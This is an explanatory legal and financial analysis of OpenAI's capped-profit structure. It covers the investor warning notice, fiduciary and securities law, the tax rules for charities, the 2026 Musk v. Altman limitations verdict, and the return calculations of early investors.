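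The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that award in 2022, in *Boardwalk Pipeline v. Bandera Master Fund LP*. The partnership agreement disclaimed fiduciary duties and conclusively presumed that the general partner acted in good faith when it relied on an expert's advice. The general partner had relied on a law firm's opinion, so it owed no damages. The case went back to the lower court and then returned to the Supreme Court. On December 10, 2025, in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, a majority held that the general partner had breached the agreement after all, even though it didn't have to pay damages. The investors could therefore pursue the controlling owner for causing the breach.

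The nonprofit also controlled OpenAI's manager, OpenAI GP. If the operating agreement protected OpenAI GP from damages, it might not have protected the nonprofit for pushing OpenAI GP to break the agreement. That would depend on whom the agreement protected.

In all three of these disputes, the investors complained that someone else had taken money that should have been theirs. None was about managers who gave up profit for a public purpose, which would be a less sympathetic complaint from investors who had agreed to put the company's mission first.

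### An example: stopping to help a rival

In the Charter, OpenAI promises to give up competing with any rival that shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close to reaching AGI first, and to help that rival instead. This commitment, which Not For Private Gain (2025) calls the "stop-and-assist clause" in its April letter to the attorneys general, could cost investors a great deal of money.

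Suppose that happened in 2021, while OpenAI LP was still a partnership. The nonprofit's board decides that a more careful rival is close to AGI, so it withdraws OpenAI's most profitable product and lends OpenAI's researchers and computers to the rival. A first-round investor who put in $10 million, and whose return was capped at $1 billion, sues the general partner.

The investor would naturally first claim breach of loyalty, because the general partner has given the partnership's business to a competitor. That would be a strong claim in an ordinary partnership. The general partner would answer that the parties had changed its duties, as section 17-1101(d) allows, and that the mission came first. It would also argue that it relied on the agreement in good faith, which is a defense even if a judge reads the mission's priority more narrowly than the board did.

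The investor could also claim breach of contract but would have trouble finding a broken term, because the investor had accepted that the company had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. But the investor might well win a claim for any payout already due.

The investor's remaining claim is under the implied covenant. The investor might argue that the parties expected OpenAI to forgo some profit for safety but never imagined that it would help a competitor for nothing. But the Charter describes this situation, and OpenAI had said publicly in 2019 that it might accept reduced or zero payouts in order to merge with a like-minded organization. Judges use the covenant to fill gaps in an agreement, and there was hardly a gap here. Damages would be hard to prove too, since nobody could know what the product would have earned or whether OpenAI would have paid any of it out.

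The general partner would probably win, perhaps before trial, if the signed agreement was at least as broad as the notice. Its position would be weaker if the facts didn't fit the Charter. The clause applies to a rival that is close to AGI, so the general partner would need some other justification in the mission for helping one that was only struggling and well-intentioned. If directors who held shares in the rival had made the decision, the investor could argue that they weren't following the Charter. If the board had misled investors about the rival when asking for their consent, the investor could rely on *Dieckman*.

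### Who could enforce the priority

Enforcing the priority against managers is different from letting them use it as a defense. Suppose instead that OpenAI's managers released a very profitable product that they knew was unsafe. The nonprofit was in the best position to respond because it controlled the manager and could order the product's withdrawal or replace the people responsible without going to court. This power would be little help if the nonprofit's own board had approved the release.

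State attorneys general could then step in. Not For Private Gain quotes *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals." Delaware's attorney general could enforce that duty because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's because the nonprofit held its charitable assets there. They had authority over the nonprofit's board but were not parties to the investors' agreement, so in practice they would have had to argue that the board had failed the charity by letting the company ignore the mission.

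Investors were parties to the agreement, so they could sue under it. Most had no reason to, since they would share in any extra money the company made by ignoring its mission. They would also have struggled to show any loss. A charitable investor such as Reid Hoffman's foundation might have cared enough to ask a court to order compliance, but it would have had to pay legal fees, and winning would have reduced its return.

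Employees were more likely to know about a breach and to object to it, but the Aestas agreement left them in a weak position after they left the company. They had to sign a release to keep their units, and they became "assignees," who could receive payments but couldn't vote or see the company's records. Once a year, an assignee could pay for an independent accountant to review the finances, but only to check that the assignee had received the right payments. The review didn't cover the mission, and the accountant couldn't show the assignee the financial statements.

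OpenAI's Charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," but this does not give every member of the public the right to sue. The public had no contract with OpenAI, and American law generally leaves the enforcement of charitable duties to the attorney general, since otherwise anyone who disagreed with a charity could take it to court. There are exceptions for a charity's own directors and for people with a special interest in it beyond that of the general public.

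California lets a private person apply for "relator status," which is permission to sue in the state's name. The state refused Musk's application in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. In his own lawsuit, Musk had to rely on a more personal connection, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust.

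### The tax reason for putting charity first

Tax law probably also influenced the wording. The nonprofit is exempt from federal income tax only if it operates for charitable purposes and doesn't serve private interests. The Internal Revenue Service treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners, so a charity that forms a partnership with investors can lose its exemption if the business is run for the investors' benefit.

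The IRS explained its approach in Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), which considered two hypothetical charities that put their hospitals into LLCs with for-profit partners. One charity chose a majority of the LLC's board, and under the operating agreement the duty to serve the community overrode any duty to make money for the owners. It kept its tax exemption. The other charity, which shared control equally with its partner and had no such term, lost its exemption.

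Courts have considered similar facts. In the 1980 *Plumstead Theatre Society* case, a theater company kept its tax exemption after selling investors a share in a play, partly because the investors had no control over the company. In 1999, the Tax Court ruled against Redlands Surgical Services because the charity had given up effective control of its surgery business to for-profit partners. In 2003, a federal appeals court sent the *St. David's* hospital case to trial because it was unclear whether the charity had kept enough control.

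OpenAI's arrangement closely resembles the successful hospital's, since the nonprofit had control and the agreement put the mission above profit. A tax lawyer would have recommended both terms even to a charity with no unusual views about AGI. OpenAI therefore could not have dropped the mission's priority from the partnership without some risk to the nonprofit's tax exemption, though that doesn't make the priority any less sincere.

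Critics have argued that the nonprofit violated its tax-exempt status. OpenAI's lawyers denied this in their 2025 letter, writing that a charity may work through a for-profit business that benefits employees and investors as long as the charity keeps control of the mission. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, the charity behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its for-profit company, a separate corporation that pays its own taxes, so the company has no outside investors whose returns must come second to the mission.

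### Whether the duty was real

In 2025, both OpenAI and its critics maintained that the priority was a real obligation. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that the company had "clearly notified" investors of the priority and had "always subordinated" profit to the mission. Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the for-profit company could make and distribute profits but was "subject to this mission."

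When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to restructure, it complained that its existing structure did not allow the board to "directly consider the interests" of investors. This is the strongest evidence from OpenAI that the rule had an effect, since a company would hardly object to a rule it thought had none. Not For Private Gain disputed OpenAI's reading of the rule, arguing that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charity, and that OpenAI wanted freedom to consider them at the charity's expense.

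In its follow-up letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain argued that the duty was enforceable. It said the operating agreement had changed the managers' duties to put the mission first, and the nonprofit fully controlled the managers. Because the attorneys general could act against the nonprofit's board, they could also act indirectly against the company. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, also described the priority as a "legally binding obligation" on management.

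The critics had not seen the full agreement either. They quoted the notice as proof that the agreement had changed the managers' fiduciary duties. That is a reasonable inference, but the notice never mentions those duties.

They also doubted that the duty had much effect on OpenAI's behavior. Not For Private Gain cited reports that the company had shortened its safety testing and had broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. A former employee told Obsolete that Altman loyalists dominated the nonprofit's board. In response to the general charge of weak oversight, OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the five independent directors who joined in the months after Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and to new safeguards such as a whistleblower hotline.

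Even if the reports about safety were accurate, proving a breach would have been difficult. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that it needs vast amounts of money to pursue its mission, and its lawyers wrote in 2025 that without more money it would fall behind rivals with no commitment to safety. OpenAI also says in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. On that reasoning, almost any profitable product helps pay for the mission, and a board could honestly put the mission first while approving nearly everything a profit-seeking board would approve. An attorney general would have needed a case in which the mission and profit clearly called for different decisions, such as a refusal to help a rival that met every condition in the stop-and-assist clause.

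## What the notice does as a warning in securities law and in court

The boxed notice could help OpenAI even where it didn't change anyone's contractual rights, because it also served as disclosure of what the company told people before they paid. An investor who claims that a company misled them has to address the company's written warnings, and OpenAI had put its gloomiest predictions in a purple box at the top.

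No investor appears to have sued OpenAI for fraud over the notice, so its effect in securities law has to be inferred from older cases. The notice has featured prominently in court only once, in *Musk v. Altman*, where the recipient was a donor.

### How a warning protects the company

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It forbids false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead by leaving out something important, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule covers private sales as well as the stock market, so OpenAI had to comply with it even though it never registered its offer.

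An investor who sues under the rule must prove, among other things, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that the investor relied on what it said, and that this caused a loss. A good warning makes it harder to show that a statement was misleading or that the investor reasonably relied on it.

Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a prediction isn't misleading if it comes with specific warnings about how it might prove wrong. In 1993 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied the doctrine to bonds that had helped pay for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, the partnership behind the casino had told buyers it believed the business would earn enough to cover its debts. The casino ran into financial trouble, and bondholders sued. They lost because the partnership had also warned in the prospectus that the casino was unfinished, had no operating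 history and could pay its debts only if it succeeded.

The court added that a blanket warning that an investment is risky would not normally be enough. The warnings had to be "substantive and tailored" to the specific prediction.

OpenAI's notice meets that standard only in places. "High-risk" is a blanket statement, and the notice doesn't mention the cost of computing power, competition from Google or the chance that the research would fail. But the lines on profit and reinvestment are specific. If an executive told a first-round investor in 2019 that payouts would probably begin within five years, and they didn't because OpenAI spent the money on research, the investor would have a weak case because the notice covered exactly that risk. The notice would be less useful as a defense if the payouts didn't arrive because of a patent dispute that the executive had seen coming.

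Congress wrote a version of this protection into law in 1995, but the statute covers only companies that file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes offerings by partnerships and limited liability companies. OpenAI would therefore have had to rely on the judge-made doctrine.

The investor would also have to prove reliance. In lawsuits over publicly traded stock, judges often presume that investors relied on the market price, which reflects what the company has said. OpenAI's interests had no such market, so each investor would have to show that a particular statement influenced them. Someone who had signed a document with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" could hardly claim to have trusted a manager's spoken assurance that it would. The argument would be even harder for an experienced buyer such as Khosla Ventures. Not having read the box would not help much, because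 courts generally expect investors to read what they sign.

The notice could also have cost people money by deterring them from investing, but they would have no claim under Rule 10b-5. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), a retailer complained that a prospectus had been too pessimistic and had discouraged it from buying shares on favorable terms. The US Supreme Court ruled that only people who had bought or sold securities could sue under the rule. That would exclude an investor who read the purple box in 2019, declined to invest, and later saw OpenAI valued at $852 billion, according to AP, even if the investor could prove that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

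### What a warning can't excuse

The bespeaks caution doctrine protects predictions and some opinions, but not false statements about existing facts. If OpenAI had falsely told an investor that a customer had signed a large contract, the advice to view the investment in the spirit of a donation would have been no defense, because the investor accepted the risk that the business would fail, not the risk that the company was lying about its customers.

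A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as merely possible. In a 1996 case about limited partnerships sold by Prudential Securities, a New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon was a foot away. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, similarly allowed investors to pursue claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, for leaving its risk warnings unchanged after it discovered a privacy flaw in the Google+ social network.

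OpenAI's statement that investors "could lose their capital contribution" was a fair warning in 2019. It would have been misleading if OpenAI had used it to sell interests a week after learning that most of the money was gone. The sentence on reinvestment could also become a half-truth, for instance if OpenAI had secretly promised the same cash to a favored investor.

OpenAI also could not have fixed these problems by adding a waiver of fraud claims to the box, because Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the act or the SEC's rules under it. The published notice contains no such waiver.

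Some private contracts include a "non-reliance" clause, in which the buyer declares that they have not relied on any statement outside the contract. Federal courts disagree about the effect of these clauses. In *Harsco v. Segui* (1996), the appeals court in New York enforced one between experienced businesses that had negotiated detailed written promises. In *AES v. Dow Chemical* (2003), the appeals court whose territory includes Delaware held that section 29(a) prevents such a clause from automatically defeating a fraud claim, though the clause is still evidence that any reliance was unreasonable.

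OpenAI's notice is weaker than either clause because it doesn't include a statement by the investor of what they relied on. It would be evidence in a fraud case, perhaps strong evidence, but an investor could still try to prove that OpenAI had said something false elsewhere.

The notice would protect OpenAI less against the SEC. The agency can bring fraud cases without proving that any investor relied on the false statement, so it wouldn't matter that investors had accepted the warning. OpenAI could still argue that its statements weren't misleading when read together with the warning.

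The question is now mostly historical for the earliest investors, because a private claim under Rule 10b-5 expires two years after the investor discovers the facts or five years after the violation, whichever comes first. A person who bought into OpenAI LP in March 2019 relying on a false statement would have lost the federal claim by March 2024.

### Why the investment was not a gift

The advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" doesn't make it a donation in law, because investors got a stake in return for their money. The risk that the stake would never pay anything doesn't make the investment a gift.

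An investment in OpenAI LP would also be taxed differently from a donation. Americans can generally deduct a gift from their taxable income only if the recipient is a qualifying charity, and OpenAI LP was a business. An investor whose stake became worthless would normally have claimed a capital loss instead.

If the money really had been a donation, OpenAI might have argued that securities law didn't apply. Under the Supreme Court's test in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), an arrangement is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), the court decided that residents of a New York housing cooperative had not bought securities, even though the cooperative called their shares "stock," because they wanted apartments rather than profits.

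The argument would probably have failed for OpenAI. It offered first-round investors returns of up to 100 times their money, which suggests they expected a profit. It also treated the interests as securities in its own documents, for example by printing resale restrictions on the cover of the Aestas agreement.

Musk's payments to the nonprofit were actual donations. The Verge lists letters from March and June 2017 in which Chris Clark, an OpenAI executive, acknowledged gifts of $5 million each. Clark also sent a letter acknowledging four Tesla cars, worth about $250,000 in total. In April 2026, Musk amended his lawsuit to ask that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, whereas an investor with a fraud claim would normally want the money back.

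### Savitt's use of the term sheet

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, and his complaint also asked the court to find that OpenAI's GPT-4 was AGI. He sued again in federal court on August 5, 2024. The main claim that reached the jury was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and that Altman and Brockman had betrayed that purpose by moving the nonprofit's work into a business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped. His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

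OpenAI's simplest defense was that Musk had waited too long. The deadline for the charitable trust claim was three years, so the claim could be too late if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. Altman had emailed him the term sheet for the for-profit partnership on August 31, 2018, almost six years before the federal lawsuit.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer at the trial, questioned Musk about the document on April 30, 2026. Musk answered, "My testimony is I didn't read the fine print, just the headline," according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026). Savitt then brought up Musk's pretrial deposition, in which Musk had said several times that he didn't think he had read the term sheet or looked at it closely.

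Reuters dates the email to August 31, 2017, but the exhibit list gives 2018, which must be right because the term sheet describes OpenAI LP, formed in September 2018. The year matters because Musk's role had changed. In late summer 2017, he was on OpenAI's board and negotiating over a for-profit company of his own design. One proposal from that September would have given him 51.2% of it. By the time he received the term sheet a year later, he had left the board and was an outsider whom Altman was keeping informed.

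Savitt next asked Musk for any message from 2018 or 2019 objecting to the plan. The Verge reports that Musk didn't point to one, but raised his voice and repeated that he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm. Savitt said that wasn't the question.

This answer was stronger than it sounded, because if Musk had no objection to a small, capped business under a charity's control, learning of one in 2018 gave him no reason to sue. He needed the wrong to have happened later. His side said the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the caps on profit. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019.

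Musk's claims could have been too late even if he hadn't read the term sheet. Under California's usual rule, the time limit for suing can start to run once a person has reason to suspect a wrong and could have discovered it by investigating. The term sheet was four pages long and came from the company's chief executive, so it would have been easy to check. But Musk could argue that even a careful reading would have reassured him, and his lawyer set out to show that.

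### Molo's use of the purple box

When Molo questioned Musk again, he turned to another email, in which Altman described the draft terms. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who later joined OpenAI's board, had forwarded it to Musk. Lawler's *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (2026), a page from The Verge's live coverage of the trial, quotes Altman as writing that "all investors are clear they should never expect a profit, see purple box below."

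"I assumed he meant what he said," Musk testified.

Both lawyers thus relied on the same warning, or on the document it headed. Savitt needed the term sheet to show that Musk knew OpenAI was taking investors, while Molo needed the box to show that these investors were unusual in having agreed to expect little and let the mission come first. The two readings are compatible, because OpenAI had told Musk both that it was creating a for-profit company and that the company would have no obligation to make a profit.

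Musk said he had trusted Altman's description of a document he hadn't properly read. People often do this with attachments, but Altman had told him in the email exactly where to look. The description was also more comforting than the document. The document's "may never make a profit" is a warning, while Altman's "never expect a profit" makes the venture sound almost like charity. The actual investors had some reason to expect a profit, given how high OpenAI set the cap.

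The term sheet posed a problem for Savitt because it describes a business controlled by a charity, whose directors owed their duties to the charity alone. It proves that Musk could have learned about the partnership in 2018, but it is much weaker evidence that he could have learned of a plan to strip the nonprofit of its assets, because its terms are close to the opposite of such a plan.

Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, testified after Musk and added a third reading. In the email where he called the structure "plain vanilla," he also asked Zilis whether Altman had offered Musk a board seat or would. The purple box evidently didn't reassure him. His reaction hurt Musk's case because it showed that an experienced adviser to Musk had understood in August 2018 that investors would focus on their returns. It also helped a little, since it supported Musk's broader complaint that the talk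 of a noble cause didn't match the structure.

Savitt also asked whether a lawyer had set terms for Musk's donations. Musk said no, but added that OpenAI was "obviously started as a nonprofit" and that its founding document ruled out private gain. Musk had therefore given $38 million without written terms of his own like those OpenAI gave its investors, which had a warning at the top. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts came without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). To prove that the gifts had conditions, Musk had to rely on emails such as one from October 2015, in which he called governance "critical" and said he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

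### The verdict of May 18, 2026

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case early over the argument that Musk sued too late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. She left that dispute to nine jurors in Oakland. The jury was advisory, so she could use its answers as guidance but remained responsible for the decision.

The jurors began deliberating on the morning of May 18. While they were out, the judge went ahead with the hearing on what Musk might receive if he won. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour, tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict.

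The jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were filed too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had "always said" she would accept the jury's answer. She adopted the finding and dismissed the claims from the bench. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

The jurors decided only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had broken it, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality." Savitt told reporters that it was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one, because in his view Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. The jury found that Musk sued too late but made no finding about his reasons for waiting.

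The jury gave no reasons for its verdict against Musk, so it is unclear whether the term sheet influenced the outcome. The jury could have reached the same verdict without it, because there was plenty of other evidence about what Musk knew before August 2021. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement of the capped-profit structure, and the next month he texted Musk about Microsoft's investment. In September 2020 Musk wrote on social media that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft."

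Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the jury found Musk had known of the restructuring plans "as early as 2021." That year probably comes from the legal deadline. It doesn't mean the jurors thought Musk first learned of the plans then, rather than from the 2018 email or the 2019 announcement.

### The written ruling and the appeal

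Gonzalez Rogers told the parties she would follow her spoken dismissal with a brief written ruling, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Under the federal rules, a judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings of fact and state her legal conclusions separately. A written ruling could therefore explain which evidence she found persuasive and whether that included the term sheet. No written ruling has appeared in the public coverage of the case.

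Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and Molo confirmed the plan. No decision from that court has been publicly reported. On an undated web page about its disputes with Musk, OpenAI states that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. The page names no appeals court, so the phrase could refer to the trial judge's adoption of the jury's answer rather than an appeal ruling.

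An appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk might have an uphill battle for that reason. The jury's speed and unanimity may matter less than they seem to, because the Ninth Circuit would review the judge's findings. *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

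Musk would have a better chance arguing that the judge made a legal error about when the limitations period began. If the breach could not have been complete until the 2023 Microsoft deal, what he knew in 2018 would matter much less. Winning that argument would probably send the case back to Oakland, where the lawyers could argue again about the warning in the purple box, but it would not establish that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

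## What investors stood to gain and how they treated the warning

OpenAI warned its first investors that they could lose their entire investment, but it also offered them returns of up to 100 times what they put in. An investor could fully believe the warning and still have good reason to invest, because the possible return was so large.

### The arithmetic of the cap

A first-round investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Suppose, for simplicity, that the investment pays either the full $1 billion or nothing. A 1% chance of the full payout is then worth $10 million on average, which is what the investor put in. If the chance is any higher, the investor comes out ahead on average, even though losing everything may still be almost 99% likely.

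That calculation does not account for the wait before a payout. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would turn $10 million into about $26 million in ten years, so they would need a 2.6% chance of a payout that far away to break even. In general, the necessary chance is (1 + *r*)^*t* divided by 100, where *r* is the yearly return available elsewhere and *t* is the number of years until the payout.

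| Years until the payout | Chance needed if money earns 10% a year elsewhere | Chance needed at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 15.4% |

The lower rows are probably more realistic, because OpenAI wrote in its 2019 announcement that it hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI." But even in the bottom right corner of the table, the investor breaks even on average with an 85% chance of total loss.

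Venture capital funds are designed for bets like this because they make many of them. A fund that made 20 separate investments on these terms, each with a 10% chance of paying in full, would have about an 88% chance of at least one success. A single success would return five times what the fund had spent on all 20.

The all-or-nothing calculation leaves out intermediate outcomes, such as a return of five or 20 times the money, which would still be a good result. On the other hand, investors would receive a payout only if OpenAI succeeded at building AI, made money from it, and then chose to distribute that money.

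OpenAI called the cap on investors' returns, 100 times their investment, "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to offer later investors a lower multiple as it made progress. It predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed its investors and staff.

Very few venture investments return 100 times the money invested, so capping returns at that level in 2019 took away little that an investor could realistically expect. This helps to explain why Birchall, Musk's adviser, called the structure "pretty plain vanilla" in August 2018. His description was wrong about control, since few businesses answer to a charity's board, but it fits the financial terms well. In the full message, which Lawler and colleagues reproduced during the trial, Birchall described himself as "a super fan of capitalism." He didn't mind investors getting rich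 but objected to the talk of a noble cause. The published parts of the term sheet don't include a figure for the cap, and Birchall may not have known it, but a limit of 100 times would hardly have changed his mind.

### Why the first investors bought in

Vinod Khosla's firm, Khosla Ventures, invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion. He has said that this was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and that he sent his firm's own investors a letter of apology, the only one the firm has ever sent. Fortune (2026) quotes his summary of the letter: "I'm doing it anyway, but I realized how foolhardy this looks."

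Khosla evidently thought he might lose the money. He was also clearly betting on a return, because an apology letter would hardly have excused giving his investors' money away. But the story flatters him, and he has told it publicly only since the bet paid off.

Khosla had mixed reasons for investing. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, reports that Khosla saw Google and the Chinese company Baidu racing ahead and didn't want Chinese AI to dominate the West. He also expected AI to transform everything, which is a reason to want a stake in it. OpenAI called its first backers "mission-aligned" and "impact-focused," and Khosla could have fit both descriptions while hoping for $5 billion, the most his $50 million could return under the cap.

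Reid Hoffman came closer to the spirit of a donation because he invested through his charitable foundation, so any return would fund its work rather than go to him. Zilis had told Musk in April 2018 that the first round would probably be largely Hoffman's money, according to an email in The Verge's list of exhibits. TubeGraph, a site that summarizes podcasts, reports from an interview with Hoffman that he had earlier given the nonprofit $10 million and received no shares for it. He then led the first commercial round even though OpenAI had no business plan.

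Hoffman also told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI needed investors because it required a huge amount of capital, and "That capital was not available philanthropically." This makes the donation language hard to take at face value. If enough people had been willing to give money in that spirit, OpenAI could have stayed a charity and kept all the returns for its mission.

Musk, the biggest early donor, gave OpenAI $38 million, which could have returned up to $3.8 billion as a first-round investment. In October 2022, four years after OpenAI had advised its investors to think like donors, Musk described his donations in investment terms. After reading that OpenAI was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, he texted Altman that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding," using the names of early stages of venture investment, in which investors get shares. He called the valuation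 a "bait and switch." Altman replied that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit company and that Musk hadn't wanted it.

### Selling to someone else

An investor may be able to sell a stake before the company makes a profit, to a buyer who hopes for a later payout. OpenAI organized such sales, known as tender offers, in which outside investors buy from existing holders at a set price.

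One tender offer, in April 2023, raised $300 million at a valuation of $29 billion. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reports that most of the company's venture backers, including Tiger Global, Thrive Capital and Sequoia, invested through tender offers. They accepted a valuation 29 times as high as the one at which Khosla had invested four years earlier.

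The donation language doesn't fit investors' purchases of interests from employees, because the employees keep the money. Money paid to OpenAI for new interests funds research, so it does at least go to the mission.

It is also unclear whether the buyers in April 2023 saw the sentence about donations. The agreement for Aestas, the employees' vehicle, dates from the same month. If the buyers took over employees' units in Aestas, the cover of their contract had neither the advice about donations nor the warning of loss.

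Another sale, of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, was under way when the board fired Altman in November 2023. Khosla Ventures had received about 5% of OpenAI for its money, according to a profile in The Information. At the $86 billion valuation, that stake was worth about $4.3 billion, or 86 times what the firm had paid, assuming its percentage had not shrunk as OpenAI sold more interests.

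### November 2023

The nonprofit's board removed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees were threatening to quit, and Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. The venture investors risked being left with stakes in an empty company if the staff moved to Microsoft.

Some investors consulted lawyers. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2023), investors were studying their options against the board but might not sue. Mathews's sources said several firms would probably share the cost of a lawsuit, though it was unclear what they would allege. All of these sources were anonymous, and a public hint about a lawsuit is an easy way to put pressure on a board.

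Venture investors normally get board seats or votes in the companies they finance, but OpenAI's investors had neither. Mathews reports that the buyers in the April tender offer received a share of future profits, with limited leverage and no control. OpenAI's website stated that the nonprofit existed to benefit "humanity, not OpenAI investors."

Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters, "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor." Investors in an ordinary company who think the directors acted foolishly can at least argue that the directors failed them, but OpenAI's investors first had to explain why the directors owed them any duty.

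Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thought that even investors who found a way to sue would have a "weak case." Companies have wide freedom to make business decisions, including bad ones, and a board may fire a founder, as Apple's did with Steve Jobs. That reasoning would apply to almost any company, but Weitzel added that OpenAI's use of a limited liability company might protect the directors further.

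Altman was back within a week, and no investor is known to have sued, so no judge ruled on these questions. The outcome suggests that employees had more power than investors. The employees could threaten to leave, and a board in charge of an AI company with no researchers has little left to control. Investors had already handed over their money, so they had no comparable threat. The employees may also have had a financial motive, because the sale at $86 billion would probably have fallen through without Altman.

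Khosla told The Information that he had invested without considering that the nonprofit's board oversaw the business. He had relied on his relationship with Altman. "I probably should have worried about it," he said. "But I didn't" (quoted in Mathews, 2023, *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*).

OpenAI had disclosed this risk when it publicly announced the nonprofit's control in March 2019. Khosla had even noticed that the structure was odd, calling the investment "almost impossible to diligence," meaning he couldn't check it properly in advance. He seems to have worried a great deal about losing money if OpenAI failed, but hardly at all about losing it if the nonprofit's board used its power.

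The investors may have accepted the warning despite the talk of lawsuits. A person can accept that a business may fail and still be angry when its directors seem to be wrecking it without stating a reason. But investors who really thought of their money as donated would have had less reason to call a lawyer.

### Money with conditions

After the crisis, new investors had a much better reason to read the terms, and unlike the earlier investors, they hadn't yet handed over their money. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* describes investors as increasingly nervous that the unusual structure could prevent them from getting a return, and OpenAI as trying to convert in response.

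In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. News reports at the time described the investment as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The main condition for conversion was that OpenAI restructure and remove the caps on returns. If it didn't do so within two years, the investors could reportedly ask for their money back. Khosla Ventures, which hadn't worried about control in 2019, took part in this round, which depended on changing OpenAI's structure.

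The size of OpenAI's next funding round depended partly on whether it restructured. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it would raise up to $40 billion, mostly from SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

The caps were also starting to matter. By the same simple estimate as before, a 5% stake would reach Khosla's $5 billion maximum return at a valuation of $100 billion. The cap was therefore just out of reach at the $86 billion valuation of late 2023 and well within reach at $157 billion. Dilution of early stakes would have delayed that point, perhaps by a year or more. Even so, investors who had accepted the caps pressed OpenAI to drop them at about the time the caps began to limit their returns.

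Investors might have wanted the nonprofit to give up control of OpenAI, but in May 2025 the company abandoned its plan to do that. It still went ahead with becoming a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that investors already knew this kind of company from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and that it doesn't limit how much they can make. SoftBank went on to pay its full commitment by the end of 2025, so it was apparently willing to accept nonprofit control as long as its return was uncapped.

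### What the investors received

According to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, OpenAI's capped returns before the restructuring took the form of "profit participation units," which the article calls "a sort of weird stock/bond hybrid." A unit had a maximum payout, like a bond, but it paid only if the company did well, like a share, and the company could decide not to pay at all.

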